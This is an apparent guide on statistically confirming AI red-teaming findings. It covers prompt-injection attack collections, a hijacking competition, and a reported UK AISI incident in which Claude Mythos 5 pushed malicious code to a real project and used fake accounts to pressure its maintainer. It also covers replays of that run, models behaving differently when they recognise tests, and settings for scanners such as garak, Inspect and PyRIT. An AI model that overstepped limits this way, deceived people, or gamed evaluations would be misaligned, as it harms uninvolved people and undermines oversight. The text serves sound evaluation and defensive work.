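Trying 50 wordings once each gives a good estimate of the average failure rate but doesn't show whether the failures are concentrated in certain wordings. Fifteen failures could come from 15 wordings that always fail or from 50 that each fail 30% of the time. Romanou and colleagues ran each variant once, so some of the wording effect they measured may be sampling noise, and they treat their estimate as an upper limit.

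The tester can tell these cases apart with just 15 more runs, one for each wording that failed. All 15 will fail again in the first case, but only four or five will in the second.

Repeating the original prompt is also necessary, because its own failure rate shows whether the exact wording is unusual. Here are some possible results:

| Original prompt, 20 runs | 50 new wordings, one run each | Likely explanation |
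|---|---|---|
| 18 failures | 40 failures | The request fails often in most wordings |
| 18 failures | 0 failures | The failure depends on the original wording |
| 1 failure | 3 failures | The failure is rare in any wording |
| 0 failures | 15 failures | The request fails, but mainly in other wordings |

In the second row, the average failure rate over new wordings could still be up to about 6%.

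Tests that compare one wording with several should use the same total number of runs. Kim found that one form of request made Qwen3 32B break the rules on 12 of 52 tasks, and that three other forms added nine more tasks. But the single form got three runs per task, while the four forms together got 12 runs per task. A task that fails 10% of the time in any wording has a 27% chance of failing at least once in three runs and a 72% chance in 12, so some of the nine may have come from the extra runs rather than the new wordings. Kim leaves a comparison with equal numbers of runs to future work.

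### Thousands of attacks that may be the same attack

Variants of one failure can also inflate a red team's results. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reports on an experiment in which a larger collection of successful attacks led to a weaker defense.

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two automated attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3 4B on 560 combinations of a user task and an injection task. PISmith found 7,132 successful injections and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The team trained one copy of the model to resist PISmith's injections and another to resist RL-Hammer's, then attacked both copies with three methods that neither had seen in training. Under the most successful of these methods, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 47.5% of test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

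The team repeated the comparison with another training method and another model. PISmith's collection gave the weaker defense in three of the four settings. This result is suggestive but not strong evidence. The largest gap was 19 failures against 11 on only 40 test tasks, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The other three gaps were only one or two tasks. The tasks were also unusually hard to defend, because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the original model.

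The suggested explanation is that both programs kept reusing the same few strategies, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete. Both have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure variety in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it could satisfy its variety measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, without details such as names and account numbers. They reduced these descriptions to a list of basic strategies, and a model scored from 0 to 1 how well the list explained attacks from another source. If the programs had kept finding new strategies, the score should have kept rising as more injections were added. For RL-Hammer it levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3 4B, and for PISmith it stopped rising after the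 first two of nine stages. The team's own program, built to reward new strategies, reached about 0.60. These scores depend on models' judgments and on one outside set of attacks, but they are better evidence of repetition than the defense results.

The number of successful prompts is a poor count of distinct failures. PISmith's 7,132 injections succeeded on only 385 of the 560 task combinations, or about 19 injections for each of the 385. It would be more useful to group the prompts by how they work and report, for each group, the number of wordings, tasks and settings tested and the failure rate in each. Text similarity is a poor way to form the groups, because injections with the same strategy can share few words and injections with mostly the same words can differ in a key instruction.

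### Moving an attack to another model

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The attempts covered 41 scenarios involving coding, computer use and other tools. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user. Of all the attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models have since been replaced.

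The organizers removed only exact duplicates, so changing one character was enough for an attack to count again. They later looked for near-duplicates in a sample of 2,679 successful attacks. In the largest group, one person had used almost the same text in 63 attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. A single idea can therefore work in many settings, but we can't tell how reliably it works because the sample excludes failed attempts.

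To test transfer between models, the organizers ran the 2,679 attacks once each against all 13 models and two others, leaving out computer-use scenarios for models that couldn't process images. Of the 44 attacks that had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the 276 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks on robust models tend to transfer to less robust ones, but not the other way round.

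Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses, but some scenarios may just be easier to attack. In the main rounds, Opus 4.5 failed in only 13 of 37 scenarios, so the 44 attacks on it come largely from scenarios where even a robust model could fail. Comparing attacks on different models within the same scenario would help separate the two explanations. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, which may have made attacks look more transferable.

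A tester who finds a failure in a weak model has little reason to expect it in a stronger one, and should test the stronger model directly. A failure in a robust model is more likely to affect other models, so they are worth checking too.

Many attacks also did not work when the organizers repeated them on the model where they had first succeeded. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Some of the attacks that did not may have exposed rare model failures that a participant caught by chance, but one rerun of each attack is too few to identify them. Dziemian and colleagues recommend running each attack several times in future competitions.

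## Replaying a real incident: the UK AI Security Institute and Mythos 5

Testers can repeat a chatbot prompt in seconds, but an agent's failure may come at the end of a run that lasted many hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, faced such a failure in July 2026. It had asked AI agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 instead submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer, who had no connection with the test, to approve it. A human reviewer caught and rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty".

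AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, so the run doesn't show how the public version of a model behaves. It still raises the question of whether the failure was a one-off or something the model would do again.

### Counting the original runs

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5. The tenth was one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and there were none in the 44 runs of the other five models.

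For Mythos 5, nine of 43 runs is 21%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 11% to 35%. The figure for all models combined, ten of 122 runs or 8%, is less useful because it depends on how many runs each model got. AISI listed 19 separate actions, but several came from the same run, so dividing 19 by 122 would not give a failure rate.

Only one of the 43 runs contained the full sequence of malicious code and fake accounts, a rate of 2.3% with an interval from 0.4% to 12%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes what Anthropic found in the other eight Mythos 5 runs counted in the 21%. In six, the model repeatedly guessed at a password, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI code reviewers. Quoting the 21% beside a description of the worst run would make that behavior look about nine times as common as it was.

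Even these intervals are too narrow, because the runs were neither identical nor independent. Some had faulty instructions that prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in seven of ten such runs, a separate count from the nine above. UK AISI reports that agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty instructions explain only part of the misbehavior.

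The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A later run could therefore fail partly because an earlier one had. Starting each run in a fresh conversation doesn't prevent this if the agents can all write to the same public website.

### Rebuilding the run

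In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run in simulation for AISI, because more runs on the open internet would have put more people at risk.

The researchers used a feature of long agent runs called compaction. When the record of a run becomes too long for the model to process, the software replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers summarized the run up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, edited the summary, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Each time the model tried to use a tool, a version of Petri, an open-source auditing tool, made up a realistic response based on the original records, so nothing the model did reached the internet.

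The edits added or corrected up to 16 pieces of information. Some removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs that the maintainer was part of the exercise. Others stated that the account was older than the exercise, that its resemblance to the exercise's theme was a coincidence, that the maintainer was not an authorized target, or that an attack would affect real people.

The researchers tested nine conditions, with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 edits, and ran each 25 times, for a total of 225 runs per model and 2,250 across the ten models. In the conditions between 0 and 16 edits, they chose the edits at random so that the result didn't depend on one particular fact. With all 16 edits, there was only one possible summary, so the 25 runs repeated a single prompt.

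Claude Opus 5 classified the runs. A run counted as continuing the attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer. By that broad definition, 42% of the 2,250 runs continued the attack.

Even the condition with no edits differed from the original, because the researchers replaced words such as "persona" in every condition. The original summary had used that word for the maintainer, which wrongly implied a simulated person. This makes the results more worrying, since Mythos 5 continued the attack without wording that could excuse it by suggesting the maintainer wasn't real.

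### What changed the attack rate

Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 edits, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs, which puts the true rate for that summary above about 89% with 95% confidence. The test could have missed a small effect, because a model that continued 95% of the time would do so in all 25 runs more than a quarter of the time.

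A direct order did lower the attack rate. The researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the model to undo its earlier actions against the maintainer. Mythos 5 then continued in three of 25 runs (12%, interval 4% to 30%), down from 25 of 25. Three attacks after an explicit prohibition is still a serious result.

The facts may have had so little effect partly because the edited summary contradicted itself. It described the maintainer as out of scope, but its ranked next steps still included submitting the malicious code. The model may have given the plan more weight than the facts. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that limits on a task usually appear in the developer's or user's instructions, not in a summary. Repeating the test with the plan removed, or with the limits in the instructions, would show how much each mattered.

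In September 2026, Anthropic published a study of four other incidents in which its models had reached real systems during cyber tests. Anthropic calls this kind of replay "resampling", and the results varied between models. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. In the replays, clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. When replays included clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it was much less likely to continue.

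Replays can also show that good behavior was a one-off. In another of the incidents, an internal Anthropic research model identified the system it was attacking as real and stopped at once. When Anthropic resampled the run, the model continued the attack most of the time. Someone who saw only the original run might have concluded that the model would reliably stop.

### Why asking the model is not enough

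Asking a model whether an attack is acceptable takes much less compute than replaying 50 turns. Järviniemi and colleagues did both, and the results differed. With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate did not change.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in conditions where they answered that doing so would cause harm. They were Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and small or absent for the others.

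The answers also changed during a run. The researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn in the 25 runs with all 16 edits, and it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated as the attack went on. New evidence doesn't seem to explain the change. Opus 5 reviewed the tool outputs from each run and judged that they pointed away from any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, were neutral in six and supported a link in one.

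Many of the model's reasons were also poor. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited a file showing that the project used Claude, but a human programmer using an AI assistant would be just as likely to have such a file. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suggest that training may have rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they couldn't check this without access to the training data.

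### A hundred new scenarios

Replaying one run can't show whether the failure extends beyond that project and maintainer. To find out, the researchers generated 100 simulated cyber challenges, each with a defined target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. They ran each scenario two to five times per model and recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

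| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
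| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

These results show that the July failure did not depend on one unusual project. Every scenario began after the permitted methods had failed, so the 60% rate at which Mythos 5 attacked outsiders doesn't apply to cyber tests in general.

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it reasoned that the attack was impractical, so its rate could rise if the attack became easier or the model more capable. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was out of scope or harmful. Its 300 clean runs would put its rate below about 1% if they were independent, but they were three runs of each of 100 scenarios. If the three runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, the limit would be 3%.

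Opus 4.8's 8% figure may be too low. In 153 of its 200 runs, the model reached its limit of one million tokens before the test ended, which prevented any later attack.

Anthropic's September study included its own simulated challenge, which had no solution within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Both organizations found Mythos 5 the worst of the models they tested. That ordering is better established than any single percentage, because Opus 5's rate was 1% in the institute's simulations and about 30% in Anthropic's.

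### Better behavior or better recognition of tests

Anthropic and AISI agree that the newer Claude models attacked less often in their tests, but differ on how much credit training deserves. Anthropic suggests that improved training contributed. Its September study found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, though it identified no single root cause of Mythos 5's behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment, because the newer models were also much more likely to recognize the scenarios as alignment tests.

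This is a problem for any repeated test. If a model behaves well because it has recognized the test, 500 runs give a precise estimate of how it behaves when it recognizes a test, but not of how it behaves otherwise.

Awareness of being tested can also make the measured attack rate too high, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may attack on the assumption that nobody will be hurt. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Its attack rate of 32% is therefore hard to interpret, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replays.

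Test awareness is difficult to measure. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that the task might be an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the task was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, or the model may have had suspicions that never appeared in its reasoning.

If Opus 5 were otherwise as prone to attack as Mythos 5, awareness of being tested would have to prevent about 98% of its attacks to bring the rate down from 60% to 1%. For Mythos 5.1, it would have to prevent about 99.5%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own audits, this awareness shaped a substantive choice in only 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2. If those shares applied to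 AISI's scenarios, awareness could explain only part of the improvement. But the audits were different tests, and AISI's scenarios may be easier to recognize.

As cheema points out, we need to know how much noticing a test changes a model's behavior, as well as how often the model notices. Comparing aware and unaware runs of the same model would help a little, but the two kinds of run may differ in other ways, and Mythos 5.1's 300 runs include only one attack to compare. A better experiment would keep the task the same and vary how realistic the simulation is. If the attack rate rises as the simulation becomes more convincing, the lower rates came partly from the model recognizing the test.

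For now, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behavior as evidence of an alignment failure even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. Mythos 5 described a real maintainer as simulated in the July incident, so a tester who discarded every failure with such reasoning would have discarded that one. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI report that such reasoning appeared in 0.76% of internal traffic from real use.

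### What a replay from the middle leaves out

The replays began when Mythos 5 had already chosen its target, created an account and made a first attempt to get malicious code run. They measured how often the model continued from there. The chance that a new run ends in the same kind of attack is

P(attack) = P(reaching that point) × P(continuing from that point)

For Mythos 5, the second factor was close to 1. The first factor is estimated from the original 43 runs, only one of which is known to have reached the point where the replays start. The overall rate therefore remains between 0.4% and 12%, and thousands more replays from that point would not narrow the range.

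For the other models, the replays only test whether a model continues an attack that Mythos 5 started, with the summary presenting the earlier steps as the model's own work. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack, but they tried to deliver malicious code in 1% or less of the new scenarios. One would expect this difference if starting an attack is a much bigger step for these models than continuing one, although the scenarios also differed from the replays in other ways. XenoSpectrum likewise reports that recognizing harm early made attacks less likely, and that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

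UK AISI uses both starting points when it tests whether models sabotage safety research. One test gives the model an ordinary task, and the other begins after earlier reasoning and actions have started the sabotage. A tester should report the two rates separately, because a model can have a high rate in the second test and a very low rate in the first.

Replays from several points could be used to estimate the first factor. Suppose 20% of runs from the start begin looking for outside targets, 30% of runs resumed from that point create a false identity, and 40% of runs resumed after the false identity is created submit malicious code. The overall rate is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 2.4%. This works only if the tester resumes from a representative sample of the runs that reached each stage. AISI resumed from one run, which it chose because it was the worst.

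A simulated copy also can't reproduce how people would have reacted. In the original incident, an outside developer examined the code and publicly warned that it was malicious, and Mythos 5 responded by trying to make its changes look safe. In a replay, a language model has to invent such exchanges. The copy seems to have been fairly convincing to Mythos 5, since only 9% of the model's runs included reasoning about whether the tool responses were simulated. That makes its replay results more trustworthy than GPT-6 Astra's, but the invented responses may still be inaccurate.

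### When a low rate is still too high

A low rate is a poor reason to dismiss an attack on a real person. Even at 0.4%, the lower end of the interval for the worst behavior, 1,000 similar runs would almost certainly include at least one such attack.

Anthropic's search for incidents suggests how rare a serious failure can be. Its first scan covered roughly 141,000 records of cyber tests in which a model might have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In one of those six, Mythos 5 uploaded the package to PyPI, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. This low rate is consistent with the 80% rate in Anthropic's simulated challenge because most of the 141,000 runs never put a model in the situation the challenge simulated.

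Frequency matters more when a developer is deciding what to fix. The replays suggest that giving Mythos 5 more facts about its target would have done little, and that an explicit prohibition would have helped but not reliably enough on its own. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access, which would limit the damage however often the model fails.

AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the first security alert, when its staff knew of only one malicious code submission, so the decision to stop the tests did not depend on a rate.

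## A procedure for confirming a suspected failure

Most findings are less urgent than an attack on a real person's software project, so the tester has time to confirm the failure before anyone acts on it. Confirming it often takes only about a hundred more generations. The same steps work whether a person types prompts into a chatbot or an automated pipeline sends them.

To illustrate those steps, suppose a pharmacy chain's chatbot must refer customers who ask how to misuse a medicine to a pharmacist. A tester asks such a question inside a role-play, and the chatbot explains how to defeat the coating that makes a painkiller hard to abuse.

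### Save the finding and set the response aside

Before sending anything else, the tester saves the whole conversation, the model version, the temperature, the length limit, the date and, if possible, the hidden instructions. Copying the conversation in full is safer than retyping it, because a stray space or an earlier turn may affect the response. A pipeline can save all this automatically. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations*, written for its open-source testing framework Inspect, recommends storing the prompt version, the configuration and the reason each run ended, which shows whether a response finished normally or hit the length limit.

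Someone who knows the subject should then read the response, especially if a scanner found it. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) ran garak, a popular open-source scanner, on three models and scored the responses with both garak's own checks and a general model judge. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six. In the invented case, a pharmacist confirms that the chatbot's method would work.

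The response that started the investigation is evidence that the failure can happen, and the tester leaves it out of every later count. The tester also leaves out any earlier tries of the same prompt that did not produce the failure, but records how many prompts came before this one, which is 40 in this case.

### Repeat the prompt until the answer is clear

The next step is to resend the identical prompt repeatedly, each time in a fresh conversation. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, usually requires fewer repeats than a test with a number fixed in advance. The tester updates a running score after every response and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

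The tester picks two failure rates to tell apart, such as 5% and 30%, and keeps a score that starts at zero. Each failure adds ln(0.30/0.05), or 1.79, because a failure is six times as likely at 30% as at 5%. Each clean response adds ln(0.70/0.95), or −0.31, because a clean response is a little less likely at 30%. If the tester accepts a 5% chance of error each way, they treat the failure as frequent when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and as rare when it reaches −2.94.

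Two failures in a row give a score of 3.58 and settle the matter one way, and ten clean responses give −3.05 and settle it the other. A tester without a calculator can use this table, which comes from the unrounded steps:

| Failures so far | Stop and treat as frequent | Stop and treat as rare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | After 10 generations |
| 1 | – | After 17 |
| 2 | If the second came by generation 4 | After 24 |
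| 3 | If the third came by generation 10 | After 31 |
| 4 | If the fourth came by generation 17 | After 38 |

The pharmacy chatbot gives two clean responses, which bring the score to −0.61, and then a failure, which raises it to 1.18. Three clean responses lower the score to 0.26, and a second failure raises it to 2.06. After another clean response, a third failure on the ninth response brings the score to 3.54, and the test stops.

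A fixed-sample test that classifies a failure as frequent if it occurs four or more times would need 24 generations to match the sequential test's accuracy. The sequential test needs about 10 on average if the true failure rate is 30% and about 14 if it is 5%, but it saves few generations at rates in between. At 15%, it takes about 21 on average and is about equally likely to reach either conclusion, so a tester should set a maximum, such as 40, and describe any failure unresolved by then as intermediate.

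Ten clean responses also don't establish that a failure is rare. They are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, and a prompt that fails 10% of the time will produce ten in a row 35% of the time. If the possible harm is severe, the tester should compare much lower rates. In a test of 0.1% against 1% with the same error limits, each failure adds 2.30 to the running total and each clean response subtracts 0.009. The test ends in favor of 1% if two failures occur within the first 185 generations, and in favor of 0.1% if the first 326 responses are all clean.

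The steps should also allow for judge errors. Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses. It will flag 9.25% of responses when the true failure rate is 5%, and 30.5% when it is 30%. With those flag rates, each flag adds 1.19 and each unflagged response subtracts 0.27, so a decision takes at least three flags or 12 unflagged responses.

### Measure the rate on a new sample

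Three failures in nine tries gives a rate of 33%, which is biased upward as an estimate of the true failure rate because the test stopped just after a failure. The bias is worse when a tester informally repeats a prompt until it fails once, then reports one failure in however many tries that took. If the true rate is 5%, the reported rate will average about 16%, because a failure on the first try counts as 100% and one on the second as 50%. If the true rate is 30%, the average will be about 52%.

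The tester therefore uses the sequential result only to decide whether to test the prompt further. To estimate the rate, the tester chooses a number of new generations in advance and completes them all, whatever the early ones show. For the pharmacy prompt, that number is 50.

### Change the wording and score everything blind

The tester also writes 40 new wordings of the request and runs each once, since new wordings usually show more about how broad the failure is than repeats of old ones. Ten harmless questions about tablet coatings serve as controls. In a pipeline, a model can write all of these, as long as someone checks that each one keeps its intended meaning.

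A tester who has just found a failure may be inclined to count borderline answers as failures too. So the tester shuffles all 100 responses together and gives them, with the requests, to two reviewers who have a written definition of failure. The reviewers don't know which wording started the investigation or how the automated judge scored each response.

The judge flagged 16 of the 50 repeats. The reviewers reject three of these flags and find one failure that the judge missed, which leaves 14 failures (28%, 95% interval 17% to 42%). They also find 11 failures among the 40 new wordings (28%, 95% interval 16% to 43%) and none among the controls.

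To check whether a few wordings account for the failures, the tester reruns the 11 wordings that failed. Four fail again, close to the roughly three expected if every wording failed 28% of the time. The model therefore seems to fail at a moderate rate on most wordings of the request, and the role-play in the original prompt probably had little effect. The investigation has taken 120 generations, including the nine sequential repeats.

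### Classify by rate, breadth and severity

Someone who doesn't know how often the content appears should rate its severity separately, based on the harm it could do. The table combines that rating with the two measurements. "Frequent" means a failure rate of at least 15%, which is about where the sequential test is equally likely to reach either conclusion. "Broad" means new wordings fail at least half as often as the original. These cut-offs are conventions, and a team can choose others, but it should do so before seeing the results.

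| | Minor harm | Serious harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and broad | Fix in a regular update | Restrict the feature now and fix it before the next release | Withdraw the feature or stop the release |
| Frequent but narrow | Log it and retest the next version | Find out why that wording works, then fix the cause | Block the wording at once and search for related ones |
| Rare but broad | Record the counts | Estimate how many incidents to expect, and fix it if that is too many | Keep the case open, add a safeguard outside the model and measure with far more generations |
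| Rare and narrow | Close the case but keep the record | Add the prompt to the tests for every new version | Keep the case open and look for wordings that raise the rate |

The pharmacy finding is frequent, broad and serious, so the company should stop the chatbot from discussing that type of medicine until it has a fix.

A rare catastrophic failure stays under investigation because even a low rate produces incidents if enough people send requests that can trigger it. If one in 10,000 such requests triggers the failure and people send 50,000 a year, the company should expect about five incidents a year.

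The breadth of a rare failure is hard to establish. If every wording fails 1% of the time, a tester who tries 40 wordings once each will see no failures 67% of the time. Testers should therefore treat a rare failure as broad until a much larger sample gives them good reason to think otherwise.

If the reviewers decide that the original response was harmless, the tester should leave the finding out of the table and close the case as a scoring error. The tester should also correct the judge's instructions, because the same mistake may affect other results.

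### Retest after a fix

A developer who changes the model needs enough generations before and after the change to tell an improvement from luck. For two failure rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number needed on each side is approximately

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which means that the test will detect a real change of this size four times in five. Here are some results:

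| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Generations on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | About 35 |
| 30% | 15% | About 120 |
| 5% | 1% | About 285 |

With samples as small as 35, many statisticians would use Fisher's exact test, which is stricter and needs about 43 on each side.

The "before" sample has to exclude the response that first revealed the failure, or even a useless fix will look helpful. If the old version is still available, the tester should run the old and new versions during the same period and with the same judge, so that a change in the serving software or the judge affects both.

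Confirming a failure requires testing new wordings as well as repeating the original prompt. Suppose the pharmacy's developer adds the tester's prompt and some close copies to the safety training data. The original prompt now fails in 2 of 50 generations, down from 14, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But when a colleague who has not seen the training data writes 40 fresh wordings, 10 of them fail, compared with 11 of 40 before the change. The model has learned to refuse one wording but still fails on others at nearly the same rate.

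The developer then trains on a much wider range of requests. The original prompt now fails once in 50 generations, and a new set of 40 wordings produces one failure. This is good evidence of a real improvement, although the failure rate over wordings of that kind could still be as high as 13%. The tester needs a new set for each round because the developer may have used the previous one for training. The tester also needs to rerun the harmless controls, because a model that refuses every question about tablets would pass all the other tests.

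### Screening thousands of prompts

An automated pipeline starts with thousands of prompts instead of one suspicious answer, and some of them will look bad by chance. Suppose a pipeline sends 5,000 prompts five times each. Suppose also that 4,900 of the prompts never produce a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of the responses to them. It correctly flags 30% of the responses to the other 100.

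If one flag in five is enough to select a prompt, the screen will select about 240 of the harmless prompts and 83 of the harmful ones, so about three-quarters of the selected prompts will be false alarms.

The pipeline can then run the sequential test on new responses to each of the 323 selected prompts. On average, it will confirm about 79 of the 83 harmful prompts and fewer than one of the harmless ones. This takes about 3,400 generations, compared with 25,000 for the screen. Reusing the five screening responses would bias the test toward confirming failures, because the pipeline selected prompts that had at least one flag among those responses.

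Sampling new responses doesn't correct mistakes that the judge repeats, so a person should read at least one flagged response for each confirmed prompt. The screen also misses 17 of the harmful prompts, and the confirmation step can't recover them.

The error limits may need to be tighter when there are many candidates. If all 323 had a true failure rate of 5%, the sequential test would wrongly classify about nine of them as frequent. Raising the upper limit from 2.94 to 6.86 reduces the risk of this error for each prompt from about 3% to no more than about 0.1%, but a prompt then needs at least four failures to reach the limit.

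Pipelines that use samples of a fixed size can apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead. For each candidate, the pipeline calculates a p-value, the chance of seeing at least that many failures if the true rate were only 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the one in position i with a limit of 5% × i/323, and accepts every candidate up to the last one below its limit. The limit for the 80th candidate, for example, is 1.24%. If the candidates are independent, no more than 5% of the accepted findings will be false on average. The simpler Bonferroni correction requires every p-value to be below 0.015%, which guards against even one false finding but misses more real ones.

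### What the tools do by default

garak's current configuration reference gives the default as five generations per prompt, but *Basic test*, part of its user guide, gives it as ten, so a tester should check the settings of the actual run. The developers suggest lowering the number to save time but recommend at least two, because a single generation can miss behavior that occurs only sometimes. Even five generations will miss a failure that occurs in 5% of responses 77% of the time.

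According to its project description, garak marks a test FAIL if any attempt produces an undesirable response, and shows the failure rate beside the verdict. This is an any-of-k rule, so the failure rate is the better figure to use. The tool can also calculate 95% confidence intervals corrected for errors by the judge (called a detector in garak), but only with at least 30 results and known detector error rates. To confirm a failure on a single prompt, a tester can raise the number of generations to 50.

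A highly rated detector can still flag many harmless responses. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* ranks detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged responses that are real failures) with recall (the share of failures that the detector catches). It rates any F1 above 0.8 as "Excellent". A detector with 80% precision and 90% recall scores 0.85. But if half of the labeled responses were failures, that detector wrongly flagged 22.5% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would flag 72% of harmless prompts at least once in five generations.

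Inspect calls repeats "epochs". According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, Inspect averages the scores from all epochs by default, and a setting called a reducer can replace the average with another counting rule. The reducer pass_at_k gives the any-of-k probability, and pass_k_k gives the all-of-k probability. Other reducers cover the most common score, a strict majority and at least k successes.

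These reducers treat a score of 1 as success. If the scorer gives 1 to harmful responses, pass_at_k is the chance of at least one harmful response in k attempts, but if it gives 1 to safe responses, pass_at_k is the chance of at least one safe response, which would make a dangerous model look safe. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* states that a response the scorer labels as having no answer, which can include a refusal, counts as 0 by default. A refusal could then count as a failure in a test where 1 means safe.

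Inspect can calculate Wilson intervals and adjust them for results that cluster, for example by wording. If a single prompt is run for 50 epochs, Inspect by default averages the 50 scores into one, which isn't enough to calculate an interval. Turning off the reducer, which does this averaging, gives the metrics all 50 scores.

PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit, needs the most care. Its max_attempts_on_failure setting, documented in Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.PromptSendingAttack*, controls how many times the tool retries a failed attack. The default is 0, so each prompt gets one attempt. If it were set to 49, the tool would stop at the first success in up to 50 attempts, which is an any-of-50 rule with the stopping bias described above. To measure a rate, the tester should leave the setting at 0 and run the attack 50 separate times. Microsoft's *Attack Configuration*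 describes labels that can group those runs in the records.

PyRIT also has a lower-level retry, which by default makes up to ten attempts when a service returns an empty response or reports too many requests. Microsoft designed it to handle connection problems, so these retries don't count as repeats of the test. But if a product's safety filter works by returning an empty response, the retries could hide some of the filter's successes, so the tester should log each retry.

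Commercial scanners may give less detail. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* explains that the company's scanner runs each attack several times but counts it once in all metrics, however many attempts succeed. A customer who wants to know whether a finding is stable should ask for the individual results.

### What published guidance covers

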